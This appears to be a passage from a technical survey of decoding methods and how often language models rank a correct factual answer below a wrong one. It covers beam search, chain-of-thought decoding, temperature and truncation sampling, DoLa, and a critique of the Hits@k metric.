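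Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, and gives "David" a probability of 0.55 and "Adam" 0.40. After "David", it divides its probability among several surnames, and the most probable, "Hume", gets 0.30. After "Adam", it gives "Smith" 0.90. Greedy decoding produces "David Hume", which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165. "Adam Smith" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, more than twice as high. These numbers are invented, and with other numbers the false name could be more probable.

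Beam search looks for answers like this by keeping several unfinished texts at once. At each step it extends all of them, computes the probability of each result and keeps the *b* most probable. With *b* = 2, it keeps both "David" and "Adam" after the first step, and "Adam Smith" is the most probable after the second. It can still miss an answer whose first token is outside the top *b*, whereas branching completes an answer from every token in the list.

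Multiplying probabilities favours short answers, because each extra token can only lower the product. Length normalisation compensates by averaging the log probability over the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

"Adam Smith" scores −0.51 by this measure. If the model gives the remaining 0.05 to "The" and continues "author of the book was Adam Smith" with a probability of 0.98 for each token, this eight-token reply scores higher, at −0.39, although its total probability is only 0.04. Length normalisation can therefore raise a reply's score because it contains predictable filler.

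On factual questions, searching for more probable answers helps only a little. Sok and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B from 50.0% to 53.0% with a beam of eight. They also generated 36 answers to each question, each starting with the most probable token for a different letter or digit. At least one of the 36 was correct for 64.2% of questions, but picking the most probable one gave an accuracy of 52.2%. When the model's own first character was wrong, the continuation from the correct character had lower entropy than the median of the other 35 in 82.7% of cases, but lower entropy than the continuation from the model's own character in only 39.9%.

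### Chain-of-thought decoding

Some lower-ranked tokens lead to a correct answer because they start a calculation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) took the ten highest-ranked first tokens and continued greedily from each. They found that this could produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning before an answer, in models that otherwise answered immediately.

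One question asked for the price of 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. PaLM-2 Large, a Google model without chat training, answered 60 dollars when it decoded greedily. When it continued from the token at rank 10 instead, its answer began "We can calculate" and reached the correct price, 64 dollars. That token doesn't name a price, so this doesn't show that "64" ranked highly at the first step.

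Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, also has to choose a branch without knowing the answer. It measures the gap between the two most probable tokens at each step of the final answer and averages the gaps:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left(p(x_t^1) - p(x_t^2)\right)$$

*A* is the set of steps that make up the final answer, and the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the two most probable tokens at a step. Δ was 0.029 for the greedy answer of 60 dollars and 0.994 for the calculated answer.

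On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, greedy decoding solved 44%. Choosing the most probable of the ten branches solved 37%, choosing by length-normalised probability solved 51%, and choosing the branch with the largest Δ solved 72%. Wang and Zhou also asked the model whether celebrities were born in an even or odd year. Accuracy rose from 57% to 95%, because in some branches the birth year came before the answer.

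The gains were smaller for models that already tended to write out their reasoning. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Mistral-7B without chat training rose from 9.9% to 25.1%, while that of the chat-trained version rose from 31.2% to 38.2%. PaLM-2 Large reached 63.2% on the full test set with ten branches, but it reached 75.1% with a single branch when the prompt asked for reasoning. The method adds even less to models that reason by default.

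In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the highest-ranked first tokens often led to nearly identical wrong solutions. They instead started ten branches from first tokens at Fibonacci ranks (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89). If the probability of a chosen token later fell below 0.2, they went back one token and branched again. Llama-3.1 8B solved 41.7% of GSM8K this way, against 36.3% with Wang and Zhou's method and 17.9% with greedy decoding. For Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, however, Wang and Zhou's method did better, by 3.9 and 3.6 points.

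### Where a long answer is decided

After a long chain of reasoning, the top-k list at the final answer mostly reflects what the model has just written. If the model has written a calculation that ends in 60, it will almost certainly repeat 60 as its answer. Another answer, such as 64, may then rank very low, even if the model could easily have reached it from an earlier step. To show which answers were still possible, the list has to come from a point before the text determined the answer.

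Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for these earlier steps in replies from GPT-3.5. At every token of a reply, they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. For each step *t*, they then calculated how probable each final answer was:

$$o_t(a) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}(a)$$

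Here *o* with subscripts *t* and *w* is the distribution of final answers after forcing token *w* at step *t*. A sudden change in this distribution from one step to the next suggests that the final answer depended on a particular token, called a forking token.

In one reply, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth and other clues. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and then named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Forcing "Robin" at token 34 led to a completely different set of final answers. A top-k list taken at the end of the reply would have shown near-certainty in the false answer, even though that answer was much less certain before token 34.

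The same effect appears in a physics question. The correct value was 8.9, but the model wrote 9.8 before it named the option. At the first digit, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 replies for each of seven tasks and tested statistically for sudden changes. They found at least one such change in 32% of replies to the type of question that included the actress, in 63% for a task that involved joining the last letters of names, and in none for a coin-flip task. Some forking tokens were ordinary tokens such as an opening bracket. Analysing each reply took about a million generated tokens, so the method is impractical for large sets of questions.

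Using high entropy to find the step takes less compute, but it often picks the wrong one. In 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B, Yeom and colleagues found that the model started to name its answer at the highest-entropy step in only 20% of cases, and within one token of that step in 32%.

The choice of where to branch matters even more in longer reasoning. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branched within solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Some forking points gave much higher accuracy than others, and forking too early often lowered it. The most common forking tokens were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "−", which determine the next line of a calculation. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* also branches where uncertainty rises, but two of its three branches insert a phrase such as "Wait," instead of following a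 lower-ranked token. A correct answer from those two branches may therefore be little evidence of what was among the model's top-ranked tokens.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct chose a common token and left out part of a GSM8K problem, while the token that began a complete solution ranked second or third. In one example, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" instead of "invited", which dropped the host of the birthday party from the count. When the researchers altered the activations to make common tokens less likely, the model chose the lower-ranked tokens and reached the correct answers. But the altered model also wrote the rest of each solution. Branching would test whether the unaltered model can reach the correct answer after "invited" is forced, with another word of similar rank forced separately as a control.

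## How decoding settings change which alternatives appear

Forcing a token can bring a lower-ranked answer into the text, and so can sampling many replies. How often the correct answer appears in the samples depends on both the model's scores and the decoding settings.

### Temperature

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but never their ranks. With the invented logits from the Washington example, the softmax formula gives:

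| Temperature | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma | Spokane | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes 0.19 from Seattle, but less than 0.01 of that goes to Olympia. Nearly all of it goes to the other wrong tokens. The derivative of the softmax formula explains why:

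$$\frac{dp(v)}{dT} = \frac{p(v)}{T^2}\left(\bar{z} - z_v\right)$$

Here *z* with a bar is the average of all logits, each weighted by its token's current probability. A token becomes more probable at higher temperatures only while its logit is below this average, and the average falls as the temperature rises. At temperature 1 the average is 5.5, a little above Olympia's logit of 5.2. It falls to 5.2 near temperature 1.5, where Olympia's probability peaks at 0.29.

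At high temperatures, the many improbable tokens in a real vocabulary take probability away from the plausible answers. Suppose 50,000 further tokens each have a logit of −12. Together they have about 0.05% of the probability at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they have about 73%, and Olympia's probability drops to 8%.

### Truncation

The tokens that top-p sampling keeps depend on the temperature, because the method adds up token probabilities until they reach *p*. With *p* = 0.8, it keeps both cities at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, Seattle alone has a probability of 0.82, so top-p sampling keeps only Seattle, and no sampled answer can start with "Olympia".

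Min-p sampling compares each token with the most probable one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it as keeping every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction *b* of the highest probability. In terms of logits, a token *v* stays if

$$z_{\max} - z_v \le T \ln(1/b)$$

With *b* = 0.1 and a temperature of 1, this keeps all tokens within 2.3 of the top logit. Epsilon sampling is simpler and drops every token whose probability is below a fixed cutoff, ε. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, report that the method's original paper used cutoffs of about 0.0003 to 0.0009, but they chose 0.05 for reasoning tasks. The three rules keep different tokens from the Washington list:

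| Temperature | Top-p, 0.8 | Min-p, 0.1 | Epsilon, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Seattle | Seattle, Olympia | Seattle, Olympia |
| 1 | Seattle, Olympia | Seattle, Olympia | Seattle, Olympia, Tacoma |
| 2 | Seattle, Olympia, Tacoma | all five | all five |

Nguyen and colleagues compare top-p and min-p sampling on a factual sentence about rainbows, which result from the refraction of "light". That word had a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p sampling still allowed "water" and "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight" and raised the probability of "light" to 80.9%.

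The table assumes that the software applies the temperature before truncating. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026), llama.cpp truncates first by default. In that order, top-p sampling with *p* = 0.8 keeps the same two cities at every temperature. At temperature 2, Olympia's probability is 0.40, compared with 0.34 when the temperature is applied first.

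Top-k sampling keeps the same tokens at every temperature, whether temperature is applied before or after the cut, because it uses only ranks. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another rule with this property, which cuts the list at a steep drop between neighbouring logits. It divides each drop by its rank, so drops near the top count more. Among the five listed tokens, the drop after Seattle counts as 0.8 and the drop after Olympia counts as 1.7/2, or 0.85, so the rule would cut the list after Olympia.

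All these rules keep the top token. If that token is false, truncation makes the false answer more probable, because it removes competitors and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that if a model underestimates log probabilities by at most δ, truncating at a cutoff of 1 − exp(−δ) removes every token that has zero probability in the true distribution. That distribution is over text, and people sometimes write that Seattle is the capital of Washington, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a cutoff to remove "Seattle".

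### Repeated sampling

When a service doesn't return log probabilities, researchers can estimate the distribution by sampling repeatedly. Sampling also helps with answers that span several tokens, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, which makes its total probability hard to calculate. Calderon and colleagues give both reasons for sampling eight responses to each question.

If an answer has probability *p* under the chosen settings, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent samples is

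$$(1-p)^n$$

If the correct answer has probability *p* in each sample, the chance that it never appears in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 samples, this is about 37% if *p* is 0.001 and 5% if *p* is 0.003. A thousand samples without the correct answer are therefore good evidence that its probability is below 0.003, but they can't distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) uses the same formula to measure a question's difficulty as the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, which is about 1,000 for *p* = 0.001.

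An answer with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear in eight samples 43% of the time. Eight samples can still be enough to estimate an average over many questions. Calderon and colleagues found that the estimated share of facts a model got right more than half the time was stable to within about half a percentage point. But eight failures on one question are weak evidence of whether the correct answer ranked high. Studies of rare answers need far more samples, such as the 1,000 per question in *Inside-Out* (2025).

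Samples reflect the distribution at the temperature used to draw them. For a single token, one can convert the ratio between two probabilities to its value at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, Seattle is about five times as probable as Olympia, and raising that ratio to the power 0.5 gives the ratio of 2.2 at temperature 1. This doesn't work for longer answers, because softmax rescales the probabilities separately at each step. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation makes the conversion unnecessary.

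### Comparing settings fairly

A comparison between two temperatures should change only the temperature. La Rosa ran every setting through the same software with the same prompts, length limits and grading program, because other researchers had found that the software alone can change benchmark scores. He also switched off llama.cpp's default truncation, which combines top-k, top-p and min-p. Someone who sets only the temperature in llama.cpp may also be testing those three rules.

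Each decoding setting needs many random seeds, but more seeds can't replace more questions because replies to the same question aren't independent evidence of a model's accuracy. La Rosa estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions along with all their replies. With only 50 questions per task, his 95% interval for one model's 30-point drop ran from 21 to 39 points.

Answers should be grouped by meaning before they are counted, since "Olympia" and "It's Olympia, Washington" are the same answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) grouped replies this way at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, there were generally fewer questions on which all replies had the same meaning, but this didn't consistently help detectors identify false answers. The extra variety exposed other answers but added differences unrelated to errors.

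Accuracy and coverage need separate figures. Accuracy is the share of replies that are correct, while coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct reply among *k*. If a model gives *n* replies to a question and *c* of them are correct, the usual estimate of coverage, which *LUMOS* (2026) writes out, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* replies drawn from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 100 replies are correct, accuracy is 2% but pass@10 is 19%. Accuracy and coverage can rank settings differently. A setting that always answers the same half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly has 50% accuracy and 50% coverage. A setting that answers each question correctly 30% of the time has 30% accuracy but 97% coverage with ten replies.

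The reasoning mode also has to stay fixed. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models 2,000 factual questions, mostly simple ones, and drew up to 100 answers to each with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy, and it often raised coverage at higher *k* even more. For Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets, coverage nearly doubled at some values of *k*. Some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on that question set was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off.

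### Measured effects on accuracy

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tested five models on factual questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with ten short replies per question at each temperature. For each model and dataset, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. It fell steadily for every model as temperature rose, and by more than 60% for some small Llama models. The study shows how easily sampling loses a correct answer at rank 1, but it can't show whether sampling would recover a correct answer at rank 2.

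*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 without this selection. For each of four recent models, the share of 1,094 questions recalled completely differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between the two temperatures, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completely recalled 15.81% at temperature 0 and 16.00% at temperature 1. The averages could be this close even if the models did better on some questions and worse on others.

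Temperature also has a small effect when the model can read the answer in a document. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. The paper cites this as a reason not to always use 0, but 60% is well above the roughly 25% expected if temperature made no difference. The median gap between the best and worst temperature was about 2 points for the shortest documents.

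La Rosa found much larger losses on tasks that require written reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of 13 open models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of replies that reached the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share of completed wrong answers didn't rise. These models lost accuracy mostly because their text became incoherent, and much less because they settled on a different answer.

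Length probably explains part of the contrast with factual questions. If each step has a 0.1% chance of picking a disruptive token, a one-token answer will almost never contain one, but a 400-token reply has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

Truncation helped La Rosa's models only where temperature had lowered their accuracy. At a temperature of 1.3, all four truncation rules raised the accuracy of the four fragile models he tested them on. At 0.7 and 1.0, none clearly improved the six more robust models in the comparison, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. He also cites a reanalysis that found min-p's reported gains indistinguishable from those of other rules once every rule got the same amount of tuning.

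To see whether sampling can recover answers that greedy decoding misses, Orly and colleagues measured the success rate for each question separately, typically drawing 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding succeeded, the success rate was 1 at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding failed, the rate was 0 at temperature 0, rose to a single peak and then fell, as Olympia's probability does in the Washington example. Many of these peaks were very close to temperature 0, so a little randomness was enough to produce some correct answers.

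For each fixed temperature, the best mixture of temperatures gave about 10% more successes for at least some numbers of samples. Choosing a single temperature to suit the number of samples removed most of that advantage. The test questions covered programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, so the best temperatures may differ for factual recall.

### Calibrating by rank

Li and colleagues asked how often the token at each rank is the right one. They gave a model the correct solution to a problem up to some point, recorded its ranking of possible next tokens, and checked where the solution's actual next token stood. They then grouped the steps into bins by the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top token. For bin *m* and rank *r*, the correctness is

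$$\hat{c}_{m,r} = \frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{t \in B_m} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{rank}_t(x_t^*) = r\right]$$

*B* with subscript *m* is the set of steps in the bin, *N* is the number of steps in that set, and *x* with a star is the solution's next token. The resulting grid shows correctness by confidence and rank. In the most confident of five bins, where the top token has a probability above 0.8, correctness was 0.907 at rank 1 and 0.039 at rank 2. The paper's caption lists the model as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but the appendix lists the 0.5B version.

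The 0.039 is a fraction of all steps in the bin, including the many on which rank 1 was right. The top token differed from the reference on 9.3% of steps, and the reference was at rank 2 on 3.9%, or 42% of those errors. The rank 2 token is therefore a poor choice in general, but fairly likely to be the reference when the top token is wrong.

Li and colleagues built three samplers on these results. Greedy-Threshold picks the top token when that token's probability is below 0.3 and samples normally otherwise, which reverses the common practice of exploring more when a model is uncertain. Calibrated-TopK keeps the ranks whose correctness in the current confidence bin is at least 0.05. Calibrated-ε predicts each token's correctness from its probability, using a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the two, and applies the same cutoff.

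They tested the samplers on GSM8K, scoring the most common answer among 32 samples, and on MBPP, a set of programming problems, where one working program in 32 counted as success. All results are percentages at temperature 1:

| Sampler | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | MBPP, 0.5B | MBPP, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 38.6 | 73.1 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Min-p | 46.6 | 76.6 | 65.0 | 76.0 |
| Epsilon, 0.05 | 46.7 | 78.2 | 61.8 | 75.4 |
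| Greedy-Threshold | 40.6 | 75.5 | 60.6 | 72.7 |
| Calibrated-TopK | 47.1 | 76.3 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Calibrated-ε | 47.1 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 72.8 |

The calibrated samplers clearly beat unrestricted sampling on GSM8K, but a fixed cutoff of 0.05 did almost as well. The smaller model also did almost as well at a lower temperature, reaching 46.9% at 0.6 without truncation. On MBPP, min-p beat both calibrated samplers. Li and colleagues point out that the MBPP score rewards variety and that their calibration data for it were noisy.

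On other tests, the best calibrated sampler raised the 0.5B model's score from 17.3% to 18.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 16.2% to 32.0% on Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Min-p reached 31.7% on Big-Bench-Hard. Greedy-Threshold made almost no difference to models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, but it raised the share of correct samples for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 problems.

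The grid counts only one reference token as correct at each step. If the reference solution has "So" and the model ranks "Therefore" first, "Therefore" counts as wrong, and so does an equally good word at rank 2. The grid probably understates how often lower-ranked tokens are correct. Most of the tokens behind the quoted figures are ordinary words, digits and operators in solutions to school mathematics problems, so the figures may not apply to the step at which a model names a city.

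### Contrasting layers to promote factual tokens

Temperature and truncation can't move Olympia above Seattle. DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, can do so because it also uses the model's earlier layers. It applies the logit lens to a set of them and picks the layer *P* whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer *L*. Each token then gets a new score:

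$$F(v) = \ln\frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)}$$

Here *q* is the token's probability at the given layer. Like min-p, DoLa excludes tokens whose final probability is below a fraction α of the highest. It then passes the remaining tokens' scores through softmax. The method is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters in later layers, so tokens that gain the most there are more likely to be true.

Suppose the earlier layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.40 and Olympia 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.62 and 0.28. Seattle's probability grows by a factor of 1.55 and Olympia's by a factor of 5.6. With α = 0.1, only these two tokens remain, and DoLa gives Olympia 0.78. If the earlier layer had given both cities 0.001, Seattle's probability would have grown more and Seattle would stay first.

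In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models. The original study reported results only for the first Llama family. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which people often give false answers, and measured how often the correct option was the most probable. DoLa raised this share from 26% to 32% for Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. The share didn't change for five models and fell for three, including Qwen 2 72B, where it went from 44% to 39%. These figures use the settings that gave each model its best result.

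On FACTOR, which tests whether a model scores the true continuation of a news text above false ones, Llama 1 7B improved from 58% to 63%. No other model's score rose by more than one point, and Pythia's fell by three. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original evaluation had treated DoLa's scores as log probabilities without first applying softmax. Correcting this reduced one of Llama 1 7B's results on TruthfulQA from 0.64 to 0.52, still above the 0.41 without DoLa.

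In a logit lens analysis, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers were both low in the early layers and rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an early one did little to separate true answers from false ones.

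## How often the correct answer is in the top-k list after a failed answer

The mistake in the Washington example comes from *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tried to count how often models give the correct answer a high score while writing a wrong one. The paper uses Seattle and Olympia to illustrate its claim that this happens often. Some models that answered about a tenth of the questions correctly had the right answer in the top 100 tokens nine times out of ten. The size of this effect depends heavily on the paper's definition of having the right answer, which is loose.

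### Hits@k on three sets of questions

Tao and colleagues tested nine open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from DBpedia (a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia), IMDB (films) and GoodReads (books). Each set had three popularity groups (head, torso and tail), and the head contained the most frequent 10% of entities.

All models decoded greedily. The prompt told the model to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if it didn't know. It included two worked examples: the capital of China, with the answer "Beijing", and the capital of Wernythedia, an invented country, with the answer "unsure".

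Their measure is Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer counts as present in the top-k list. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on DBpedia, in percent:

| Measure | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 9.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Hits@5 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 36.9 |
| Hits@10 | 61.3 | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| Hits@50 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| Hits@100 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

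Tao and colleagues write in the text that this model has a Hits@5 of 57.9%, but the nearest value at *k* = 5 in their tables is 57.8%, for Llama 3 70B. They also write that Hits@50 exceeds 80% in all three groups, but in the tables only the head group exceeds it. The tables are the safer source, though they may contain errors too. For example, Llama 3 8B scores 69.7% on popular IMDB items at both *k* = 50 and *k* = 100, while its scores on the less popular items rise by 11 to 13 points.

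Hits@k covers all questions, including those the model answered correctly. If every correct reply was also a hit, the correct answer was in the top 5 for about 43% of the failed questions in the head group and in the top 100 for about 89%.

### What counts as a hit

Tao and colleagues counted a hit if any of the *k* tokens shared at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. They accepted partial matches because a tokenizer may split a name into pieces.

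Many irrelevant tokens pass this test. "Netherlands" contains "the", so any list containing "the" would count as a hit whenever the answer is the Netherlands. The token "191" would match every year from 1910 to 1919, "Johnson" would match any other Johnson, and "Olympic" would match Olympia.

The rule also misses some correct tokens, because tokens of one or two characters never match. Sok and colleagues found that, with Llama 3's tokenizer, the first token of the reference answer has one or two characters for about 42% of the questions in their three English sets. If a model ranks "Ol" second and would complete it as "Olympia", Hits@k doesn't count it. The rule could be too strict on some questions and too lenient on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

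Hits at rank 1 give a rough check on how often a hit leads to a correct answer, because the model continues from the rank 1 token. Tao and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 17.2% for Llama 3 8B on DBpedia, and its written answers on popular items were 9.8% accurate. If both figures describe the same questions, at most 57% of the rank 1 hits led to a correct answer. The 17.2% may also be unreliable, because it appears in the same sentence as the doubtful 57.9%.

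### How many hits could be accidental

Tao and colleagues don't report how often the list would match a wrong or unrelated answer. Without that baseline, a high score at *k* = 100 is hard to interpret, because a list that long can match an answer by chance.

Suppose each token has an independent probability *r* of an accidental match. The probability of at least one such match in the list is

$$c_k = 1 - (1-r)^k$$

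With *r* = 2%, a list of 5 would score about 10% and a list of 100 about 87%, even if the model knew nothing about the answers. If a share *s* of questions has a genuine match and accidental matches are independent of it, the measured score *H* is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, which gives

$$s = \frac{H - c_k}{1 - c_k}$$

The next table applies this correction to Llama 3 8B's scores on popular DBpedia items. The accidental rates of 1% and 2% are invented.

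| k | Hits@k | Accidental at 1% | Genuine share | Accidental at 2% | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 5% | 46% | 10% | 43% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% | 57% | 18% | 53% |
| 50 | 83% | 39% | 73% | 64% | 54% |
| 100 | 90% | 63% | 74% | 87% | 28% |

The last column falls from 54% to 28%, which is impossible because a genuine match in the top 50 is also in the top 100. A constant rate of 2% must therefore be too high for the lower ranks. Of the questions without a hit in the first 50 tokens, 43% gained one in the next 50, or about 1.1% per token. Accidental matches at roughly that rate could explain all the hits added after rank 50.

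At *k* = 5, the genuine share stays above 40% whether the rate of accidental matches is 1% or 2% per token, so such matches account for little of the score. But the rate may be much higher near the top of the list, where words related to the question are concentrated. At 5% per token, the genuine share in the top 5 would be 33%.

The popularity results are ambiguous for the same reason. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on DBpedia falls by almost half from the head to the tail, while its Hits@100 falls by only 3.4 points. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that models retain rare facts but fail to express them. Accidental matches would produce the same pattern, since a token such as "the" matches a rare answer as easily as a famous one. Hits@5, which leaves fewer chances for accidental matches, falls by 11.4 points.

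Hits@100 is lower on IMDB than on DBpedia for every model, and Tao and colleagues conclude that models have poorer memory for specialised domains. But Llama 3 8B answered 20.7% of the popular IMDB questions correctly, about twice its accuracy on DBpedia. The gap in Hits@100 may instead come from a difference in how easily other words match the answers in each set.

### Abstentions and the "unsure" filter

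In all three groups, more than half of Llama 3 8B's replies to the DBpedia questions were uninformative, Tao and colleagues' term for replies of "unsure", empty replies and repeated strings. A large share of the failures were therefore abstentions, not false statements.

The paper doesn't report Hits@k separately for abstentions and false answers. In the head group, the share of questions with a hit at *k* = 5 is 38.5 percentage points higher than the share answered correctly. Over 50% of questions get uninformative replies and at most about 40% get false answers, so the extra hits could all belong to abstentions, or nearly all to false answers. Abstaining with "Olympia" at rank 2 may reflect low confidence in a partly learned answer, which is a different failure from confidently naming Seattle.

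To test whether abstentions hide usable answers, Tao and colleagues filtered the list and let the model try again:

1. Take the top-k list for a question to which the model replied "unsure".
2. Remove every token that starts with "uns", is empty, has fewer than three characters or consists only of very common words such as "the".
3. Add the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue from there.
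4. Check whether the new answer is correct.

This method follows only one branch, which it chooses without knowing the answer. On popular DBpedia items, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6% and Llama 3 70B's from 11.2% to 23.0%. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, and Llama 2 70B's accuracy on popular IMDB items did not improve.

The test is better evidence than Hits@k because it measures whether finished answers are correct. It also gives a much smaller effect than Hits@k for the 8B model, whose accuracy rose by 3.8 points although its Hits@5 was 38.5 points above its accuracy. Part of the difference comes from the filter, which tries only one candidate, discards short tokens that may begin a correct answer, and does not change false answers. The gain therefore does not measure everything the model could have answered.

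More than half of the 8B model's replies were uninformative, so a gain of 3.8 points means that fewer than 8% of the uninformative replies became correct. Most of the other new answers were probably false, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. Tao and colleagues present the filter as an analytical probe and don't recommend it for use in products.

The new answers could include guesses too. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Washington but has to name a city there will sometimes say Olympia. A fair test would compare how often the filter produced a correct answer with how often a random choice among plausible answers would be correct.

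### The authors' defence of Hits@k

Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures knowledge, not just which words tend to occur together. They first note that the gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears in every domain they tested. Second, Hits@k ranks the models differently from accuracy, which they take to mean that it measures something else about them. They announce a third reason but number only two, and conclude that the tokens represent usable knowledge. The filter results support that conclusion most directly.

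| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the filter | Hits@5 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16.0 | 18.3 | 25.9 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.4 | 13.5 | 23.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.9 | 9.3 | 46.1 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 15.6 | 48.0 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.3 | 20.1 | 54.5 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
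| Llama 3 70B | 11.2 | 23.0 | 57.8 | 92.1 |

All figures are percentages for popular DBpedia items. Neither of the two numbered reasons rules out accidental matches, which would also appear in every domain. Differences between the tokenizers may partly explain the different ranking. The three models with the lowest Hits@100 all have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, while the other six have well over 100,000. A larger vocabulary contains more long tokens, and only tokens of at least three characters can match. Tao and colleagues instead attribute newer models' higher scores to more recent and broader training data, which may also contribute.

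The results for Qwen2 1.5B are the hardest to reconcile with the interpretation that Hits@100 measures usable knowledge. The model answered 1.2% of the questions correctly, and only 2.4% with the filter, yet its Hits@100 is higher than that of Llama 2 70B, which answered 16.0% correctly. Under that interpretation, Qwen2 1.5B would know more of these facts than a model with over 40 times as many parameters.

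### Exact first tokens

A stricter count accepts only the first token of the correct answer. Sok and colleagues ranked this token on questions that models got wrong and averaged the results over 16 models. Adding up their rank groups puts the token in the top 5 for 29% of errors and in the top 50 for 59%. The corresponding estimates for Llama 3 8B under the three-character rule are 43% and 82%. The studies used different questions and models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the matching rule. Sok and colleagues' prompt also required an answer and didn't offer "unsure" as an option.

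The top-5 results include errors in which the model chose the correct first token and then went wrong. Based on the averages, only about 14% of all errors had a correct first token at ranks 2 to 5 from which the model could complete the correct answer. Some of these completions may be guesses helped by the forced token.

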